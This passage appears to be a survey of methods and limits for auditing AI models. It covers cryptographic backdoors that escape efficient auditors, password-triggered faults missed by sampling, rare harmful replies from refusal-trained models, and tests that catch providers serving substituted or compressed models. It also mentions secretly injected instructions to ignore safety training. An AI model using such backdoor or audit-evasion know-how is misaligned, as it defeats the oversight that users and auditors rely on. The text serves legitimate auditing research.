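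If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators exist, no efficient auditor can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits in general. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a circuit so that no efficient observer can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour was the original. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function that has a secret key, and publishes an obfuscated version as f. After learning the trigger x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which works on every input except x* and leaves the value at x* looking random. The circuit for f* uses this key on all other inputs, and at x* it returns a stored bit, the opposite of f(x*). The attacker obfuscates this circuit too.

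A third circuit, which uses the punctured key but stores the correct bit for x*, shows why the auditor fails. It behaves exactly like f, so obfuscation hides the difference between the two. Switching the stored bit turns this circuit into f*. An auditor who noticed the switch could tell the correct value at x* from a random bit, which the punctured key rules out.

In this construction, f and f* disagree on one input out of 2ⁿ, where n is the input length. An auditor with unlimited computing power would succeed easily, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n. An efficient auditor fails even with the complete code and the trigger x*. It would succeed if it also had the original key, because it could then compute the correct value at x* and compare it with the model's output.

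Decision trees are an exception. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on each value until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, the auditor can run the tree on the suspicious input and raise an alarm if the leaf is too deep. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If f and f* disagree on x*, they also disagree on every input that matches x* in the bits the two trees check on the way to their leaves. To keep the disagreement rate within ε, the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 40, so at least one leaf is at depth 20 or more. A random input reaches a leaf that deep in f with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*, and a test that raises an alarm at depth 20 is rarely wrong, whether the auditor is running f or f*.

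This check needs no examples and only one run of the tree, so it is faster than any possible learning method. It requires access to the code, because the depth of the leaf cannot be determined from the tree's answers. Christiano and colleagues call such defences mechanistic because they use the way a function computes its answer.

Mechanistic checks are harder to design for other programs. One natural check for Boolean formulas looks for gates that receive inputs they would rarely get on random data. Thomas Read found a formula whose backdoor this check would miss. The backdoor is triggered by exactly one input, and on random data every gate receives every pattern of inputs with probability at least 1/8.

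Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic construction, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obscure in a looser sense. They also point out that a departure that arises in training need not work for a random trigger, so the learning defence may not apply to it. An auditor who can examine the training process and its data may still have enough information to find the trigger, much as the original key would be enough in the game.

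### The dispute over query-only audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than queries. They recommend access to the weights and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. They noted that, as far as was publicly known at the time, outside audits of the leading systems had relied on queries and limited documentation.

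Much of their case concerns the search for failures. A model accepts too many inputs to try them all, so an auditor who can only query it has to guess which ones matter. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to move towards a failure step by step. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this kind of search on an open model and reusing the resulting prompts. An auditor with the weights can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back.

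Access to a model's weights can also provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' political views. Queries can turn up examples of pandering, but finding none is only weak evidence that the model doesn't pander. It is stronger evidence if no classifier can predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity, though Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect. They also point out that queries can't separate a model from the filters around it, so an auditor may not know which of them blocked a request.

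Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms without looking inside them, rejected these arguments in the mathbabe blog post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She replied that she doesn't guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how a system treated real people. If it treats black patients badly, she has found what she was looking for. In her view, finding the faulty component is a job for the people who fix the system, and an auditor who also sold repairs would have a conflict of interest. She would not worry about a system's underlying reasoning as long as it consistently passed a well-designed set of tests for discrimination.

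For the systems O'Neil describes, this is a good answer. A hospital's records show whom its algorithm selected for extra care, and comparing rates between groups tests a few features chosen in advance, which needs neither queries nor weights. Records of actual decisions also avoid unrepresentative test prompts. But a new model has no records, and old records don't show how a system would treat people it hasn't yet been used on. Nor can an auditor use them to ask the kind of follow-up question that makes query access so powerful in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. In the comments on O'Neil's post, one reader worried about confounding factors in historical data. O'Neil told another reader that systems need constant monitoring because things change in unexpected ways.

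Casper and colleagues have the better argument when an audit is meant to show that a system has no serious hidden fault. As they say, a finite number of queries can't guarantee this without further assumptions. But the obfuscation theorem shows that an efficient auditor with the weights can't guarantee it in general either. The case for giving auditors the weights is therefore the practical one that methods using them find more faults in the networks people actually build.

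Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, take a position between the two. They consider queries the minimum for any audit, and would add access such as the model's probabilities when the audit needs it. To decide how much more is necessary, the auditor fixes the claim and the acceptable error rates, then works out what evidence the test requires. The theorems of Price and colleagues allow this kind of calculation. If the claim is that a service is within 0.1 of the published weights on 50-token texts, the provider can either reveal probabilities or answer about a thousand times as many queries.

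Developers worry that wider access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without copying the weights, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. But examining the weights this way does not show that customers receive answers from them. Cen and Alur point out, in favour of queries, that their results definitely come from the system under audit. An auditor has to query the service itself to find out whether it runs the advertised weights.

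## Why do rare behaviours escape audits by sampling?

An auditor who queries the service has to choose the prompts, and a fault may appear on very few of them. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test drives include hardly any snow. Even if nobody has hidden anything, these tests reveal little about how the car will perform for a customer in a snowy region, who encounters snow on nearly every trip.

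Suppose the deployed model matches the reference except on a set of prompts called the trigger set. Let ε be the probability that an audit prompt falls in this set, and δ the probability that a prompt in real use does. For the car, ε might be 0.001 and δ close to 1. The chance that m independent audit prompts all miss the trigger set is (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.001, the auditor needs 1,000 prompts on average to draw the first one from the trigger set, 2,995 for a 95% chance of drawing at least one, and 4,603 for a 99% chance.

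An auditor needs about 3/ε prompts for a 95% chance of detecting a departure. After m prompts without a departure, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of ε above about 3/m, and cannot put a limit on δ.

The rule assumes that every trigger exposes the fault. If the car fails on only a fifth of snowy trips, a test trip reveals the fault with probability 0.0002, and a 95% chance of detecting it takes about 15,000 trips.

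Rare faults can also escape when audit prompts come from the same distribution as real ones, because real use involves far more prompts than the audit. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, consider a chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred.

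### How far off the estimate can be

Srivastava turns the missed triggers into a bound on how well an auditor can estimate risk. A loss between 0 and 1 measures how bad each outcome is, and L is the gap between the average loss on triggers and on other inputs. Whatever method the auditor uses to estimate the average loss in real use from m random audit prompts, the expected error in the worst case is at least

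(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

Suppose the car's failure rate is 20 percentage points higher in snow, so that L = 0.2, and the customer drives only in snow. After 100 test trips with ε = 0.001, the bound is about 4.5 percentage points.

The proof compares two models, one safe and one that differs from it only on triggers. Their risks in real use are at least δL apart. The coupling argument used earlier for batches of answers shows that the auditor sees identical results from both with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. When the results are identical, the auditor has to report the same number for both models. That number's distances from the two true risks add up to at least δL, so its average error is at least δL/2. Srivastava's bound is half as large because the proof counts an error only when the estimate falls on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks, and counts it as only δL/2.

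An auditor who chooses prompts may do much better than this. A test engineer who thinks of snow can simply drive in it. To limit such auditors, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random. A hash function assigns each input a number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below ε. The function is random enough that earlier replies give no clue to where the next trigger lies. Each new query then hits a trigger with probability ε, and m queries hit one with probability at most mε. The resulting bound is

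(εL/4)(1 − mε).

This bound contains ε instead of δ because the hash function selects triggers without regard to how people use the system. On average, triggers make up the same share ε of real prompts as of audit prompts, so the unsafe model adds only εL to the risk. With the car's numbers and 100 queries, the bound is 0.000045, about a thousandth of the bound for random sampling. The theorem therefore does not show that a fault as common in real use as the car's can escape an auditor who chooses the prompts.

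### Triggers that depend on a secret

A fault that is common in real use can still escape an auditor who chooses the prompts if real prompts contain a secret. In Srivastava's computational theorem, each input has two parts, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x for a function f. Random inputs almost never satisfy this equation, but the deployment environment can produce inputs that always do, so δ = 1. Srivastava assumes that f is a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to invert only with a secret key, and concludes that no efficient auditor can tell the unsafe model from a safe one.

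The theorem requires that the auditor cannot compute f, because otherwise the auditor could pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair. Srivastava states this condition, but it is not enough for the proof. One-wayness makes it hard to find π for a given x, but an auditor can choose both. The textbook version of the RSA cipher, a standard candidate for a trapdoor one-way function, raises π to a fixed power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number. Since 1 to any power is 1, the pair (1, 1) is a trigger under every key, and an auditor can find it with one query. The proof requires an unpredictable f, such as a pseudorandom function, for which nobody without the key can name an input together with its output.

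The real barrier here is probably the number of queries rather than computation. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a random 128-bit password, and the customer's software adds the password to every real prompt. An auditor who tries one password per query finds the right one within m queries with probability at most m/2¹²⁸. Unlimited computing power doesn't help, because a normal reply rules out only the password tried. This example has the same gap between ε and δ as Srivastava's and needs no cryptographic assumption.

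When the auditor can read the code, computation becomes the barrier. If the code contains only the output of a one-way function applied to the password, an efficient auditor could not recover a working password, although one with unlimited computing power could.

Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable*, prove a limit that also depends on the number of calls. They call a learning algorithm stable if removing one training example rarely changes its prediction by much. Suppose "rarely" means at most 1% of the time, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of certifying an unstable algorithm. If the tester assumes nothing about the algorithm and can train it only 100 times, even a perfectly stable algorithm passes with probability at most 14%. The constraint, which Luo and Barber call computational, limits the number of training examples the tester feeds to the algorithm but not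 the tester's own calculations.

### Using a probe

Srivastava also considers an auditor who can read the model's internal activity and has a sample of real prompts. This auditor uses a probe, a classifier that flags inputs when the internal activity suggests a trigger. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags minus the share of other inputs it flags. If it flags 85% of triggers and 5% of other inputs, γ is 0.8. If this probe flags 13% of real prompts, triggers make up (0.13 − 0.05)/0.8, or 10%, of them.

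Dividing by γ magnifies the sampling error, so estimating the share of triggers to within r requires on the order of 1/(γ²r²) real prompts. This number does not depend on ε, because the auditor no longer relies on audit prompts to find triggers.

Srivastava claims the same rate for estimating the overall risk, but the proof has two gaps. First, it estimates the average loss on triggers using audit prompts, which contain very few triggers. Second, the formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes is biased. Suppose triggers make up 10% of prompts, the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The formula then gives an average loss on triggers of about 0.56 instead of 1.

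An auditor who can grade the model's replies to real prompts doesn't need a probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of 738 grades is within 0.05 of the true loss with 95% confidence. A probe is more useful when grading is slow or expensive, but the auditor has to know its error rates and needs some known triggers to measure them.

The lower bounds describe the worst case. Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models hide behaviour in this way. Snow is a recognisable condition that a tester could think of, and many faults in language models probably also have some structure that an auditor can exploit.

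### Prompts closer to real use

The most direct remedy for a mismatch is to audit with real prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers replayed past users' conversations with a new model and counted how often it misbehaved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they used about 1.3 million conversations to study four models in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at data from real use. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, forecasts from the replays were right about whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. Forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in only 54%.

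This is good evidence for auditing with realistic prompts, but the 3/ε rule still applies. Even if one model answered all 1.3 million conversations without a fault, the auditor could rule out only fault rates above about 2.3 in a million. The replays also can't include uses that customers have not yet thought of. Outside auditors don't have the provider's logs. They could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share, but OpenAI points out that people may not share sensitive conversations and that AI use has changed since the collection began.

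### Sampling failures more often

Importance sampling draws suspicious cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of input x in the distribution of interest and q(x) its probability in the test, then

rate of failure under p = average of p(x)/q(x) over the failures in the test, counting every success as zero.

Suppose the engineers suspect snow and make half of 1,000 test trips snowy. The car fails on about 100 of the snowy trips. If snow makes up 0.1% of ordinary trips, each failure has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002. A test of 1,000 ordinary trips would be unlikely to include a failure. For the customer who drives only in snow, each failure has weight 1/0.5 = 2, so the same data give an estimated failure rate of 20%.

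The engineers must already suspect snow, whereas Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, let an algorithm search for suspicious inputs. They estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would rank a chosen token as the most likely next token after random text. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would on average find less than one case where the chosen token ranked first.

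Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate how changing each input token would affect the score of the target token, then test more of the inputs that raise that score. One method adjusts each position in the text independently. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that jointly raise the score. The independent method did better on smaller models, and the random walk did better on larger ones.

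Another of their methods estimates the probability of the target token without finding an input that produces it. The method records the model's activity just before the output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, one along a direction that favours the target token. Pairing the first part of every record with the second part of every other turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are also independent, which uncorrelated parts may not be.

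Importance sampling performed better in these experiments, but Wu and Hilton explain why a method that does not need examples could still be valuable. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit string. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, so importance sampling would estimate that hash's probability as zero. Treating the output as random immediately gives the right answer, about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

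The ranking also depended on a correction that no auditor could make, because it used the true probabilities. Wu and Hilton's error measure is undefined when an estimate is zero, as many raw estimates were, so they adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), using an error measure that is defined at zero. Without the correction, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and the recombination method tended to overestimate.

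Their own method, multilevel splitting, replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. An event with probability one in a million, for instance, can be split into six steps that each have probability one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the internal states closest to producing the target, copies them and varies the copies. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, recombination did better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that an auditor looking for dangerous faults might reasonably prefer.

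### Rare replies to a single prompt

A model that picks its words at random can also misbehave on rare occasions when given a prompt the auditor has already tried. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. An auditor who samples one reply per prompt would miss the harmful behaviour on most of those requests.

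To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, sample from the altered model, and weight each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the estimates. One rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The smaller figure is too low to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples.

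Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, go further by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often. They tested events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹, for which ordinary sampling would need about 10¹¹ replies to get a standard error of 10% of the event's probability. They used simple events, such as whether a particular token appears anywhere in a short text, so that they had reliable true values to compare with their estimates. For single-token events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included in the comparison. The models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters.

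Yang and colleagues warn that the training may find only some of the ways in which an event can happen. If an event can happen in two equally likely ways and the altered model almost never produces one of them, the estimate will usually be about half the true value. The weights of the sampled replies can still look stable, so the auditor may not notice the error. These methods also require access to the model's parameters, or at least a way to alter the model and calculate the probabilities of its replies, and most customers of a commercial service have neither.

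### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures that are too rare to appear in the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability, however small, that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

Let p be the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour on a given prompt, and let Q(n) be the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, suggests that −ln Q(n) often falls as a power of n. Suppose −ln Q(n) is 8 for n = 100 and 4 for n = 1,000. The probability of the behaviour is then 0.03% on the riskiest prompt in a hundred and 1.8% on the riskiest in a thousand. If −ln Q(n) keeps halving with every tenfold increase in n,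 it reaches 1 at n = 100,000, and the riskiest prompt in 100,000 produces the behaviour 37% of the time. Auditors who test only a thousand prompts can therefore get warning of a prompt this risky.

Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful reply. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that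 fitted a curve to all the scores.

Their experiments draw test prompts and real prompts from the same distribution, so the car's problem cannot arise. Angell and colleagues also made accurate forecasts for unseen prompts, but they randomly split 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests between the two sets. Nearly every request therefore appeared in both, in different words.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the test lacks a rare kind of prompt, the line describes only the common kinds, and the forecast can be much too low. They tested this on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. A better way of drawing the line won't help if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones. Srivastava's models are an extreme case, because they behave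 exactly like the safe model on everything outside the trigger set.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make forecasts from small tests more accurate, while discouraging changes that would make it riskier. In a game where the model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. However, the provider would have to do the training, and Schwarzer and Niekum caution that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

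Another option, suggested by Wu and Hilton, is to audit with prompts from a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive in use. Suppose every prompt is at least a thousandth as likely in the audit as in use. Then δ, the probability of a departure in use, is at most 1,000 times ε, the probability in the audit. An auditor who wants to show that δ is below one in 10,000 therefore has to show that ε is below one in ten million. That takes about 30 million ordinary samples, or an estimator that is reliable at such low probabilities. For the model with the secret password, if the audit covers every possible password equally, the factor is 2¹²⁸ instead of 1,000, and no feasible number of samples is enough.

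## Which changes do tests of commercial model services detect?

A provider that compresses or fine-tunes a model usually changes most of its weights. This slightly changes many answers, even to ordinary prompts, so a few hundred such prompts may reveal it. Since 2024, several groups have built tests based on this expectation and run them on commercial services. Each test reduces the answers to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers determines which changes the test will miss, however many answers the auditor collects.

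### Comparing answers word by word

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, give the reference and the deployed model the same prompts and compare the two batches of answers. To do this they need a kernel, a function k that scores how alike two answers are. For one prompt, let y and y′ be independent answers from the reference P, and z and z′ independent answers from the deployed model Q. The maximum mean discrepancy is

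MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

If P and Q are equal, answers from different models are on average as alike as answers from the same model, and the three terms cancel. The auditor estimates each term from the samples and averages the result over the prompts. To learn how large the estimate can get by chance, the auditor repeats the calculation with both batches drawn from the reference.

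The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. With this kernel the formula simplifies to

MMD = Σᵢ Σᵥ (Pᵢ(v) − Qᵢ(v))²,

where Pᵢ(v) is the probability that the reference puts token v at position i. The test therefore compares word frequencies at each position and ignores how the positions go together. If the two bits of the earlier toy example are the two tokens of a single answer, the Hamming discrepancy between independent bits and a repeated bit is exactly zero, and more answers do not help.

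The one-hot kernel avoids this gap. It is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise, and its discrepancy is positive whenever P and Q differ. With enough answers it separates every pair of different models, but an auditor never has enough. Suppose the reference chooses between two words with even odds at each of 50 positions, and the deployed model chooses the first word 60% of the time. The auditor collects ten answers from each model to each of 25 prompts. The chance that any two of these answers are identical is below one in a billion, so the one-hot test will almost certainly find no matches. The Hamming test adds up the small shifts at all 50 positions, and its result is about five standard deviations from zero. The one-hot test is a form of repeat counting, which needs about √N samples, while the Hamming test estimates a manageable list of frequencies.

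Gao and colleagues tried both kernels and three other tests on five open models, using 25 prompts from Wikipedia and answers of up to 50 tokens. They compared the full-precision (32-bit) weights with versions rounded to 16, 8 and 4 bits and with a watermarked version that makes some words more likely. At ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of the five, but its power against 16-bit rounding was much lower. Gao and colleagues suggest that the Hamming kernel does not capture this difference. The difference may also be too small to detect with this number of answers, because the formula squares each shift, so a shift one tenth the size counts for a hundredth as much.

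They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the data, or 42 training steps, the test's power was above 50%. This held even when the training examples were computer code and the audit prompts came from Wikipedia, which supports the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's output on unrelated subjects too. Replacing the model with a different one was even easier to detect. Among 13 models, power was 100% for every pair except some within the Llama family. For example, it was 75% for the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

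In summer 2024, the Hamming test flagged 11 of 31 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. Nine companies ran the endpoints, all of which served Llama models. The test flagged these 11 even though it accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit weights. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and the company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The models are now old, so the count no longer describes the market, but most later tests are compared with the Hamming test.

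### Ranking answers against a local copy

The Hamming test needs repeated answers to the same prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, request only one answer per prompt from the service and generate 100 more on a local copy of the reference. They score every answer by how unusual its words are. At each position, they rank the vocabulary from most to least likely under the reference and take the logarithm of the rank of the word that appears. The score is the average of these logarithms over the answer.

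The rank statistic r is the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, with ties broken at random. If 73 of them score lower, r is 0.73. When the deployed model equals the reference, the service's answer is another draw from the same source, so r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The auditor collects one r per prompt and applies the Cramér–von Mises test, a standard way to measure how far the values depart from an even spread.

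This test needs the model's weights, so it works only for open models. It also reduces each answer to a single score, so a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same will pass. Shifts in opposite directions can cancel when the auditor pools the prompts. For example, if every answer ranked in the lower half on 50% of the prompts and in the upper half on the rest, the pooled ranks could still be evenly spread.

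Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests at 100 paid answers each. They averaged each test's power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. A test that cannot detect substitution would score 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

| Compressed model | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
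| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test is modestly better than the Hamming test at 4 bits, and neither is much use at 8 bits. Both tests detect cruder changes more easily. When a provider secretly adds instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety training, the rank test scores between 0.86 and 0.90, and the Hamming test between 0.75 and 0.82.

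Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, also use a local copy but look for a few very odd answers instead of an overall shift. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference. They add up the surprisals in an answer, subtract the total that the reference would expect, and divide by the standard deviation:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, and Hₜ and σₜ² are its mean and variance. After adjusting for the service's randomness setting, they count the answers with z above 3. An answer from another model is likely to contain some word that the reference would hardly ever choose there, and such an event is strong evidence even if it is rare, like the advert that appears in 1% of answers.

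Mei and colleagues set each test's alarm level high enough to tolerate many honest ways of running a model. At 200 requests, with a tenth of the answers coming from another model, the rank and Hamming tests had zero power on short answers. The new test had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and on long answers it missed one deployment of that release almost every time. The honest configurations include some 8-bit and 4-bit weights, so the test is not designed to detect compression, and services running 4-bit weights passed it on short answers.

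### Benchmark scores and text classifiers

Many customers would begin with a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) scored five models before and after rounding their weights to 8 bits. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions, Llama-3 70B fell from 78.17% to 77.84%. The difference between two runs varies randomly by about 0.2 points, so one run of each model would not reliably show the gap. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. The largest loss was on a mathematics benchmark, where Llama-3 8B dropped from 20.4% to 15.2%.

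Engineers try to preserve a model's benchmark total, but the total does not show changes that cancel out. If compression makes 200 of a model's right answers wrong and 200 of its wrong answers right, its score stays the same even though 400 answers have changed.

Trained classifiers did no better on compressed models. Cai and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version of a model and tested them on 1,000 more from each. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7% across eight compressed models, about the same as guessing. The same kind of classifier is about 98% accurate at telling apart answers from unrelated models, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models from one series.

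One likely reason is that a classifier judges each answer alone. Rounding the weights may make a word more common after one prompt and less common after another, so no general rule links the word to the compressed model. The Hamming test compares answers to the same prompt and can use shifts in both directions. Alternatively, a general rule may exist that training failed to find.

Asking a model what it is works even less well for this purpose. Models typically named their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time.

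Cai and colleagues also reran the Hamming test on compressed versions of smaller models and found power below 0.2, usually near 0.05. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, who found the test strong against everything except 16-bit rounding. Shorter answers, fewer of them, and less random sampling partly explain the low 8-bit figures in the rank-test study. But Cai's group used similar Wikipedia prompts and the same answer length and randomness setting as Gao's group. Until someone explains the discrepancy, an auditor should not treat the median of 77.4% as the chance of catching a provider that serves an 8-bit copy.

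### Tracking the probabilities of one token

An auditor with logit access can learn far more from each answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities that the service reports for the most likely tokens. Because these numbers vary a little between identical requests, the auditor collects a batch of readings at each of two times, averages each token's log-probability within each batch, and takes the mean absolute difference between the averages. To estimate how large this difference would be by chance, the auditor shuffles the readings between the batches and recalculates it.

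Suppose a change to the model moves a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.5025. An auditor who sees only sampled text needs hundreds of thousands of answers to detect the change, because 1/H² is about 320,000. If the service instead reports log-probabilities that vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, the auditor needs far fewer readings. The change moves the true log-probability by 0.005, so the averages of about 70 readings before and 70 after differ by three standard errors.

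To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models. They made some by fine-tuning on 1 to 512 examples, and others by setting weights to zero or adding random noise. They report the AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score when it compares the original with an altered version than when it compares the original with itself. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

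| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions, compared one by one | 0.878 | $332 |
| Hamming test | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra questions come from MMLU, and they work fairly well here because the test compares accuracy question by question, so gains and losses cannot cancel. Tests using log-probabilities were still much more sensitive. They reliably detected when one weight in 1,024 had been removed, whereas the Hamming test needed half the weights to be removed. They also detected fine-tuning on a single example. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, was hard for all the tests to detect. One step of LoRA moved the weights of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

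One arbitrary prompt is enough to detect these changes because they affect the whole network, but it would not detect a change confined to a trigger set. The method can also miss a change that does not affect the first token, such as a setting that makes long answers stop sooner. The auditor compares the service with its own past behaviour, so a provider that ran the wrong model from the first day would pass.

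The main obstacle is limited access to log-probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that replied through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details, so nobody outside the providers knows how many of the suspected changes came from new weights.

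### Prompts on which two tokens tie

An auditor with only sample access can recover much of this sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for border inputs, which are prompts after which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

The method depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. A model gives every possible next token a score, and with two candidates whose scores differ by g, the sampler picks the higher one with probability

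p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose a change to the model shifts g by a small amount δ. The evidence in one answer is then proportional to

δ² p(1 − p)/T².

When the two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is 1/4, so the evidence grows without limit as T falls. If one token is ahead by any fixed amount g, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like e^(−g/T), which is faster than the T² in the denominator shrinks, so the evidence falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version for any number of tokens and call this split a phase transition.

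When two tokens are tied and δ = 0.01, the first token's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.5025 at temperature 1, which is the change that took hundreds of thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 0.50 to 0.99995. A handful of answers is then enough to detect the change, because a prompt that used to get two different replies now nearly always gets the same one.

Exact ties between tokens occur in practice because computers round the scores, though they would almost never occur between real-valued scores. Other customers' requests also disturb the calculation slightly, so the reply can vary between near-tied tokens even at temperature zero. To find prompts that produce these near-ties, the auditor sends many one-token prompts, three times each, at the lowest temperature allowed, and keeps those that get more than one reply. Among 20,000 prompts per model, between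 105 and 1,182 qualified. Searching for a good test can be infeasible in theory, but it takes fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services.

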